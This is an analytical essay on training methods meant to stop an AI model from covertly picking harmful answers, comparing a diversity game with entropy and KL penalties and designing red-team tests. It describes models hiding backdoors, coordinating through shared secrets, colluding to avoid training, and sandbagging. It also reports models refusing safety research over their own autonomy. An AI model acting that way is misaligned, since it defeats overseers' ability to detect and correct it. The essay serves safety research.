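Pfau and Irving acknowledge that this equilibrium is the same as the best policy under an entropy bonus, an even choice among everything the reward leaves open. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* describes the general connection through a game in which Nature picks a probability distribution and a decision maker tries to predict the outcome. Nature's best strategy is the distribution with the most entropy, and Alice is in much the same position as Nature. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that adding a reward for variation to a reward for correctness also selects the even choice when the correct answers fall into groups of equal size.

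The ideal game also has a problem when there are many acceptable answers. A program with twenty two-way choices has about a million acceptable versions, so Alice wins about one round in a million at the equilibrium. If she always gives the same insecure program while Bob keeps choosing evenly, she still wins one round in a million. Bob could win every round by accepting something else, but that would raise his win rate by only a millionth. Alice can't gain more than that by changing strategy either, so the pair is very close to an equilibrium even though her program is always insecure. Pfau and Irving wanted a game whose *approximate* equilibria are safe, and the ideal version of this one does not meet that goal with a million acceptable answers.

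The game also does less than an entropy bonus to prevent hidden messages. Suppose Alice uses two bits that Bob can't see to pick one of the four correct answers. Over many rounds the four answers come up equally often, so Bob can't predict her choice and she still wins 25% of the time. An entropy bonus would penalise her for using the secret bits.

The same trick lets Alice coordinate across requests, as the ten-program backdoor requires. If ten copies of Alice share a random number that Bob can't see, they can use it to include the backdoor's feature in all ten programs one time in 1,000 and in none of them otherwise. Each program then has the feature as often as it would under an even choice, but the whole backdoor appears with probability 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³⁰. Developers could prevent this by showing Bob everything in Alice's context before he picks a classifier, or by playing one game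 over the whole series of programs.

### Short prompts as classifiers

Pfau and Irving's hope for doing better than an entropy bonus lies in restricting Bob. Instead of any rule at all, he would have to choose a short prompt, and a base model (a language model without further training) would turn it into a classifier. An answer y to a request x is evil under the prompt e if

P(y | x, e) < P(y | x),

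meaning that the base model finds the answer less likely after reading Bob's prompt than before. If the prompt is "use library B", programs that import library B become more likely and Bob accepts them, while programs that import library A become less likely and count as evil. Bob and Alice never exchange messages, so developers avoid the practical difficulty of training models over several turns of dialogue.

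The earlier program with 60 bits of variable names and a choice between a safe and an unsafe library shows what this could achieve. In the unrestricted game, Alice wins one round in 2⁶¹ and gets no usable signal. In the restricted game, Bob has only two prompts, one for each library. If Alice always uses the unsafe library, Bob asks for the safe one, rewrites her program with it and wins every round. If she uses each library half the time, she wins half the rounds. So Alice gets a large reward for varying the library and none for varying the names. The number of versions that use each library doesn't matter either. An even choice among texts used the unsafe library 64 times out of 65, and the game with two prompts brings that down to half.

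A classifier that separates designs by some visible feature spreads Alice's choices over those designs, including any that only she knows to be bad, so Bob doesn't need to know that one library has a flaw or be able to explain it.

All this assumes that short prompts can distinguish every kind of evil answer. The short prompt "Check for overlapping fragments" would catch the flaw in the message-reassembly programs. But a weakness that arises from how forty lines of code interact might have no short description, in which case Bob could not ask for programs without it.

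### How quickly could training get there?

Pfau and Irving expect an exponential speed-up over an entropy bonus on tokens if a prompt can describe any safety-relevant feature in a length proportional to the logarithm of the program's length. The speed-up comes from ignoring irrelevant variation, such as arbitrary renamings of variables, because no short prompt can describe it.

Some theory supports a gain of this kind. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) studies repeated games with too many options to list. After T rounds, a player with N options can reduce its average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight to roughly √(ln N / T). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. Getting within 0.1 of the best fixed choice would take on the order of 10,000 rounds when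 choosing among the prompts and a million when choosing among the texts. Most of this reduction in rounds benefits Bob, since Alice still writes whole programs, although a coarse prompt gives her a large target to hit.

The result requires an *oracle*, a procedure that looks at the opponent's past moves and returns the best reply, and random noise added to the scores before the oracle picks. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that with exact best replies the shortfall can grow with √N, which is far too much for 10⁴⁷ options. They tried two ways of adding noise to debates between language models, and the noise improved the outcome in some scenarios. Reinforcement learning is not an oracle of either kind, so the theory is at best a rough guide to how Alice and Bob would train.

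Their guarantee also applies only to the players' average play over many rounds, which approaches an equilibrium. In any one round, a player may be using a single fixed answer. Alice might always give answer 3 at one stage of training, then always give answer 1 once Bob has learned to counter 3. A developer who deployed only the final version could get a model with one fixed preference. Keeping many versions and picking one at random for each request would avoid this, but the developer would have to store and run them all.

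Restricting Bob also weakens what he can demand. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a player can come within ε of the best possible result by choosing evenly from a list of only

k ≥ ln(c) / 2ε²

moves, where c is the number of options the opponent has and wins count as 1 and losses as 0. If Bob has 10⁴⁷ prompts, Alice can come within five percentage points of her best win rate with a list of about 22,000 programs. That is good news for training, because she doesn't have to learn to spread her choices over 2⁶¹ texts. But many different lists will do, and she can pick one whose programs all share some feature that no short prompt describes.

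Current models are poor at choosing unpredictably without help. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that training models to be helpful assistants seems to make them easier to beat in games that reward unpredictability. *Do Language Models Mix* (2026) tested six newer models on matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, with unequal prizes. An opponent fitted to half of each model's choices played against the other half. It earned between 16% (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56% (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than it would have at equilibrium. When the models had a randomizer, this extra gain fell to 14% or less, and against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna it was indistinguishable from zero.

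Alice would probably do better than these models, which were not trained against a Bob who punished their habits. A randomizer helps less with open-ended work, where nobody has listed the options, and Alice could use its output as a shared secret to coordinate across requests unless Bob could see it too.

Pfau and Irving are unsure whether the game still works well under limits on computing power and data, but they think such limits are easier to build into a game than into an entropy bonus. For example, one could restrict Bob to classifiers that a circuit of limited size can compute, and then study the resulting equilibrium. The figure in their post that shows the game outperforming entropy penalties is a conceptual illustration with made-up data.

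### Collusion between Alice and Bob

An entropy bonus works poorly when the answers a model avoids never come up in training. Bob could help, because whenever he beats Alice he writes an acceptable answer of a kind she didn't give, and developers could add these answers to her training. But Pfau and Irving warn that if Bob shares Alice's hidden goal, the two might collude by avoiding the moves that training would reward (exploration hacking). This is a realistic worry if both start from the same base model.

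Bob wouldn't have to do anything suspicious. Suppose Alice always gives answer 3 while Bob keeps choosing evenly among the four classifiers. Alice wins 25% of rounds, as she would at the equilibrium, and can't gain by changing. Only Bob is passing up reward, since he could win every round instead of 75%. A developer who looked only at win rates would conclude that training had worked.

UK AISI points out that exploration hacking could let models cause harm even when every policy that maximises reward is safe, and this is an example. Developers could use the check proposed for debate, which is to train a new Bob, ideally from a different base model, against a frozen Alice. If Alice has a fixed habit, the new Bob's win rate should climb from 75% towards 100%. In the unrestricted game with a million acceptable answers, the win rate would already be near 100% and couldn't climb, which is another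 reason to prefer coarse classifiers.

### Could the game make a good model worse?

Greenblatt objects that the game could push a well-behaved Alice towards harm. Suppose developers succeed in focusing Bob's classifiers on whether an answer is evil in the ordinary sense. If Alice always gives harmless answers, Bob loses whenever he accepts harmless ones. So he reverses the classifier, accepts only harmful answers and wins every round, as long as he can write a harmful answer that scores well. Alice then does best by giving harmful answers half the time. Greenblatt sees no way to get from a game that encourages harm half the time to one that encourages it almost never, and thinks this defeats the proposal.

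The arithmetic supports him. If Bob can ask for "harmless" or "harmful" and Alice is harmless with probability p, she wins p of the rounds when he asks for harmless answers and 1 − p when he asks for harmful ones. The most she can guarantee is winning half the rounds, by setting p = 1/2. The number of versions doesn't matter, which looked like an advantage with the two libraries but hurts the developer here. If 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers is harmful, a random draw gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, but this game would give one 50% of the time. Bob would also get regular practice at writing harmful answers that pass every check.

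The objection reflects a general property of zero-sum games. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, Alice has a strategy that wins at least a share v of rounds whatever Bob does, where v is the value of the game. This requires at least a share v of her answers to satisfy each prompt that Bob can use and satisfy himself. So the game sets a minimum for every kind of answer Bob can ask for, including harmful answers if he can ask for them, and it limits any one kind only by requiring Alice to give the others too.

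Pfau first replied that an ideal choice in proportion to reward would almost always be good. If very few acceptable answers are bad, "always be nice" is already close to an even choice, while "always be evil" is far from it. Greenblatt answered that this relies on the ideal game, which restricting the classifiers was supposed to replace. He seems right. The ideal game also doesn't reward Alice for being close to an even choice. With 10,000 acceptable answers, one of them bad, she can guarantee one win in 10,000 by choosing evenly. She loses that guarantee whether she always avoids the bad answer or always gives it.

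### Most prompts have nothing to do with safety

Pfau then agreed that restricting the classifiers changes the game significantly, and offered a different defence, that only a small part of what Bob can ask for relates to safety. If Alice is benign, Bob will look for prompts that she rarely satisfies, and most of these will concern harmless structure or style. If she is secretly pursuing S, he will look for prompts whose accepted answers seldom serve S, which pulls her away from S.

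Suppose Bob's prompts divide the acceptable answers into 1,000 kinds, ten of them harmful, and each prompt accepts one kind. At the equilibrium Alice gives each kind 0.1% of the time, so 1% of her answers are harmful. The game therefore lowers the rate of harmful answers from 100% to 1% for a model that would always have chosen them, but raises it from 0 to 1% for a model that never would have. If developers think there is a 5% chance that their model would always choose harmful answers, and that otherwise it never would, the game lowers the expected rate from 5% to 1%. With Greenblatt's two classifiers, it would raise the rate to 50%.

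So this defence resolves much of the objection, but it also weakens the reward signal that is supposed to correct Alice, because with 1,000 kinds she wins at most one round in 1,000. Adding more harmless prompts dilutes the harm further but also makes the signal weaker.

Pfau also claims that Bob would keep Alice's probability of serving any one hidden goal to at most v. He calls the argument heuristic, and it assumes that her possible goals are hard to serve together without losing visible reward. That assumption holds in the toy game, where each answer excludes the others, but fails where S is compatible with everything Bob asks for. If his prompts are "use recursion" and "use a loop", Alice can alternate between them and put the same backdoor in every program. To stop her, Bob needs a prompt that rules out that backdoor.

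Pfau gave two further answers to Greenblatt's point about reversed classifiers. The first is that Bob prefers narrow classifiers, which gives the prompts a natural direction. Narrow classifiers do suit Bob, since Alice is less likely to satisfy them. But when harmful answers are rare, "contains a backdoor" is much narrower than "contains no backdoor", so Bob would prefer the classifier that selects for harm. Greenblatt has the better argument here. Pfau's second answer is that an output serving many harmful goals at once would be visibly bad, so the ordinary reward or an audit would block it. This is more persuasive, but it only prevents Alice from serving all her hidden goals in one answer, and she could still serve one at a time.

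### How much safety is enough?

Pfau argues that the move from harm half the time to almost none depends on what developers require, and distinguishes three levels.

| Requirement | What it means for Alice | What it assumes about Bob's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No mode collapse | Her answers cover almost everything that reasonable starting points would lead to | It is enough if she satisfies almost every prompt some of the time |
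| Low correlation over side objectives | She has a hard time choosing flaws that all serve the same hidden goal | She has to spread her answers over all the prompts that flag safety issues |
| High stakes | The total probability of all harmful side objectives is low | Many more prompts accept no harmful answers at all |

The game is best suited to preventing mode collapse, because it sets a minimum for every kind of answer, which is what preventing collapse requires. Pfau's example is a request to improve a method for attacking a system to find its weaknesses, where each prompt requires the solution to draw on a particular paper. No single answer can draw on every paper, so Alice has to vary the answers.

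This could help with the research-advice example, where a random draw would almost never mention the problem the team has overlooked. If Bob can ask for advice that discusses that part of the experiment, Alice has to give it in at least a fraction v of her answers. With v at 1%, there would be about a 39% chance that the problem came up in fifty answers. Bob has to think to ask, and a colluding Bob would not, but no human needs to have noticed the problem already.

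Low correlation is harder to achieve, and it permits considerable harm. Pfau accepts that every choice might benefit some hidden goal, as long as it isn't always the same one. Suppose there are 50 possible flaws, each useful to a different goal, and every program contains exactly one. If Alice has to choose evenly among them and can't coordinate out of Bob's sight, the chance that ten programs all contain one particular flaw is about 1 in 10¹⁷. A plan that needs ten matching flaws would almost certainly fail, but all ten programs are vulnerable. That might be a good tradeoff for a company worried about a model quietly preparing its own escape, but it's a bad one if ordinary attackers can use whichever flaw they find.

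Pfau's intuition that the first two levels are "not too hard" is based on the difficulty of satisfying many prompts at once. The intuition is plausible for research proposals, which have to commit to an approach, but less clear for code. A long program has room for many features, and since the classifier only measures how likely a text is under a prompt, Alice might make her program more likely under several prompts by adding comments that mention the requested features.

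Pfau largely concedes the objection when the stakes are high. Developers would need many more prompts that rule out every harmful side objective. He calls this a very strong assumption and doubts it holds when the harm is a backdoor in code. Almost any short prompt about code allows some programs with backdoors, so Alice could satisfy it and still include one. He acknowledges that this is basically Greenblatt's original objection.

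Greenblatt would skip the game and directly reward several measures that developers expect to correlate with harmless answers, combined with a KL penalty towards human work. One commenter guessed that everything depends on how much freedom a model has when training falls short of the optimum, and that reducing this freedom requires some view about which answers are likely to be dangerous. Developers could build such a view into the game by restricting Bob to answers that a trusted imitator of human work would be reasonably likely to write. Bob could then no longer win by asking for a backdoor that people would almost never write. But this would bring back the reliance on human work that the game was meant to avoid.

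## What has been tested, and what would a good test look like?

An experiment could largely settle the dispute between Pfau and Greenblatt over which remedy works better, but nobody appears to have published one. Since May 2025, researchers have proposed several tests and run experiments on related questions. None of these experiments seems to have measured whether a training method can remove a model's hidden preference among answers that score equally well.

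### The proposed tests

UK AISI's Alignment Team suggests comparing four methods on tasks with a hidden adversarial objective: GFlowNets, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and diversity games like the one between Alice and Bob. The team does not specify a model, a dataset or a measure of success.

Its general plan for testing alignment methods fills some of these gaps. A red team gives a model a misaligned goal, using any training data and method within a limit on computing power. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did. The test measures how much of the planted behaviour survives. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a *model organism*.

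A commenter asked Pfau how close the game was to restraining a mildly superhuman system. Pfau said this was hard to measure, but he described a more specific test that would make him fairly confident the method was useful if it passed. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. The method would pass if the rate of vulnerable code returned to its baseline in a number of steps that was, say, linear in the number of vulnerable examples.

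To check this, researchers could repeat the experiment with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 vulnerable examples. The training needed to undo the damage should grow about eightfold from the smallest set to the largest. If it instead grew with the square of the number of examples, it would grow 64-fold, and removing a habit learned from a lot of data would soon take too much training to be practical.

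A simple model suggests that a linear result is possible but may still be costly. Suppose each program involves one choice between a clean and a flawed library, and a single adjustable number d sets the odds, so that the model picks the clean library with probability 1/(1 + e^d). Imitating N flawed examples in steps of size η reduces that probability to about 1/(ηN). An entropy bonus with weight α then needs roughly

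N / (α ln(ηN))

steps to make the odds even again, which grows slightly more slowly than N. But if α is 0.001 and ηN is 1,000, this is about 145 steps for every flawed example. A test should therefore report the number of steps per example as well as how it grows.

UK AISI suggested another kind of test in its funding call. One side trains a model so that even the most successful inspector of its answers does badly, while a red-team agent keeps repairing the inspector. UK AISI asked how effective this loop would be. If the inspector had to predict which acceptable answer comes next, its role would be much like Bob's.

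### What researchers have run since

Pfau and Irving said in May 2025 that they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets, but they do not appear to have done so. In August, UK AISI still said it knew of no prior work on a red-team/blue-team protocol. Greenblatt mentioned early experiments by Fabien Roger on the KL approach but gave no results. Pfau said that comparing the KL penalty directly with the game would be valuable.

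The Alignment Project could have funded such work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available. It describes three of the funded projects, two of which are indirectly relevant. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are studying what AI systems should remember and what they should forget. A model that cannot remember earlier jobs would be less able to coordinate its answers across them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which of many possible models training will produce. But a model chosen this way could still have a fixed preference among answers.

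Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects, a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and a study of what data agents need in order to reflect honest human preferences. None of these five projects is about unexploitable search. Applications are closed, and according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

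*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, tested a related problem, comparing seven ways of stopping a model from picking up bad behaviour as a side effect of training on something else. The researchers had a limited amount of data showing the behaviour they wanted. Adding it to the training mix was not enough, while a KL penalty applied to that data did better than more sophisticated methods. All seven methods showed a trade-off between capability and alignment. The experiment measured both for each method, as a test of unexploitable search should. But the model had no hidden objective, and the researchers already had examples of good behaviour to train on.

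Other results are no closer to a direct test. In AISI's experiments with KL penalties, Golechha, Black and Bloom gave the model flawed tests, so cheating earned extra reward. Diversity training has made models' answers more varied, but those experiments didn't include a hidden preference to remove. Work on subliminal learning has shown how traits spread but hasn't tested whether these remedies stop them. Holland and colleagues' 2026 paper on debate is the closest to the problem of hidden messages because it measures how much a transcript reveals about a hidden variable.

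### A design for the test

One experiment can combine the proposals. A red team plants a preference in a capable coding model for a feature that the visible tests ignore. In the earlier example of reassembling messages, the feature could be a missing check for overlapping fragments. Every task must also have a clean solution that scores just as well, or the experiment will measure reward hacking instead.

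The red team could also plant a harmless preference in the model, such as always choosing one of two equivalent libraries, much as the BADA55 researchers used a marker in place of a real weakness. A program can count these choices without error, and nobody has to create a dangerous model. Real vulnerabilities are harder to count, but testing with them shows whether a method works on harms that people care about, so a good experiment would include both.

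The visible reward would be the share of ordinary tests a program passes. For work without automatic tests, researchers could use *sandwiching*, another of AISI's ideas, in which less expert people supervise the model and more expert people check the result. Ordinary programmers would score the code, and security specialists would then look for the planted flaw. The alignment team warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, so the methods could succeed there and still fail on harder tasks.

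After planting the preference, researchers would train separate copies of the model in different ways.

| Further training | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| None | The size of the planted preference |
| Visible reward only | How much ordinary training removes by accident |
| Visible reward with an entropy bonus, or a GFlowNet | Whether rewarding randomness is enough |
| Visible reward with a KL penalty towards an imitator of human code | Whether a human reference does better |
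| The game between Alice and Bob | Whether it improves on the simpler methods |
| Visible reward plus a test for the planted flaw | The result when developers know what to look for |

A test of the KL penalty should not use the original model, from before the red team's work, as the reference policy. The penalty would then pull the copy back to its clean state and look much more effective than it is. Developers with a misaligned model may have no clean version to return to. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a newsletter, notes that for many behaviours there is no saved version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, because some emerge during the first stage of training.

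The methods also should not have access to correct examples for the test tasks. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* reports experiments with models that deliberately performed badly unless given a password. One to four demonstrations of correct behaviour, with answers about a hundred tokens long, mostly removed the deliberate failures. A few clean programs might remove a planted flaw just as quickly, but a developer who doesn't know what is wrong cannot be sure which programs are clean.

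### Measuring harm and coordination

The main measure would be the share of answers that contain the planted flaw, at equal visible reward. A method can lower that share by making the model worse at programming, so researchers would compare only programs that pass the visible tests and check that the pass rate has not dropped.

Suppose one method leaves the flaw in 5% of answers and another leaves it in 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each method is

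n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which is about 2,200 for p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07. If researchers compare four methods with a common control and correct for the extra chances of a fluke, they need about 3,100. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 94% takes about 8,200, but visible tests are cheap to run.

Rare flaws are much harder to measure. Distinguishing a flaw rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 answers per method. That is a good reason to plant a strong preference and measure how much each method reduces it, although a method that works on common flaws might not remove rare ones.

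Researchers also can't learn much about a method from one trained model, even with thousands of answers, because another training run might end differently. If the true flaw rate typically varies by about one percentage point between runs, they would need five or six runs of each method, with 2,200 answers per run, to detect a difference between flaw rates of 5% and 7%.

The rate of harm does not show whether a model is coordinating its answers through a shared secret, as Alice could in the game with Bob. One model might decide independently whether to put the flaw in each program, while another puts it in all ten programs of a batch or in none. Both can have a flaw rate of 5%, but the ten-program backdoor works only with the second model.

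Researchers can detect this by giving the model jobs in batches of ten that share something, such as a date or a random number, and counting the pairs of flawed programs within each batch. In total, 220 batches contain 9,900 pairs of programs. If 5% of the programs are flawed, the independent model produces about 25 pairs of flawed programs and the all-or-nothing model about 495. The same 2,200 answers would usually be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.03. But a model could use a signal that the batches do not share, so the red team should choose the signal and keep it secret from the batch designers until they have finished.

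### What a planted preference can show

A method that cannot remove a planted preference would probably also fail against a model that was trying to keep one. Removing a planted preference is weaker evidence that the method would work against such a model, because a model that has only imitated flawed code has no reason to resist correction. A model with its own goal might avoid the answers that training would reward, or find another way to serve the goal after training removes the first one.

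How researchers plant a behaviour also affects what they find. MINT Research reports that *The Model Organism Lottery* used seven training routes to plant quirks in 54 versions of two small open-weight models. The results cast substantial doubt on using such models as stand-ins for real ones in interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. Later experiments used seven variants of a model that prefers Italian food and seven of one fixated on submarines in military contexts, all showing their planted behaviour at matched rates. Whether the planting route also affects how easily training removes a preference is a separate question, but using several routes is a sensible precaution.

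UK AISI lists several ways to create misaligned models: prompts, direct changes to a model's internal activity, reinforcement learning, poisoned data and adversarial environments. It also asks whether researchers could create a model that misbehaves only after a certain number of steps, to imitate long-term deception. Such a model could pass Pfau's test if researchers measured vulnerabilities only early in a task. Adversarial training has in some cases made a planted backdoor worse, so researchers should also measure the flaw under conditions not used in training.

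The red team could make the test harder by planting a goal instead of a specific flaw. It might train the model to leave code open to later attackers without telling it how. If the model first used a weak library, then started leaving out input checks once training had removed that habit, the experiment would show a weakness in the method that Pfau's version could miss. The model's goal would still come from people, though, and the model might know less about its own training than a more capable system would. The test could therefore support a claim that a method removes certain kinds of preference, but not that it would work on every goal a model might develop.

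### Looking for sabotage that nobody planted

Researchers can also look for misaligned choices in unmodified models. In the AISI case study mentioned earlier, published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants. Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the user and the results of the assistant's actions for all four models, including itself. The tasks included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors to flag suspicious activity. Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model.

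An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the assistant had given a reasonable justification for an action that was not the best one available. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused the work openly, for example because they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

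This search could easily miss exploitable search, which it was not designed to find. The grader had a description of good and poor work for each scenario and looked for work that fell short, but a model that misuses its choice among acceptable answers does good work every time. Reviewers dismissed the flagged cases because the choices had reasonable justifications, and such a model would have a reasonable justification for each choice too. The sabotage results also depended on whether individual transcripts looked like sabotage, so a preference that showed up only over hundreds of transcripts would not have counted.

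Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. Choosing between two sound options gives it that confidence. The models also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Without written reasoning, the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%.

A small change would make the design more useful here. Researchers could offer the assistant two monitors that score equally well on every visible measure, but one of which, on close reading, is more lenient towards a certain kind of behaviour. In half the runs the monitor would watch the assistant, and in the other half it would watch a different model. An assistant with no stake in the outcome should choose the lenient monitor about equally often in both. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about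 390 runs of each version. Souly and colleagues compared refusals in the two situations and found no overall difference, but they did not report such a comparison for choices between equally good options.

A test could also place the choice inside routine programming, which would make the test harder to recognise. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, partly because their subject matter was so sensitive. It is hard to test for sabotage of safety research without raising such suspicions, but almost any programming job involves a choice between acceptable libraries.
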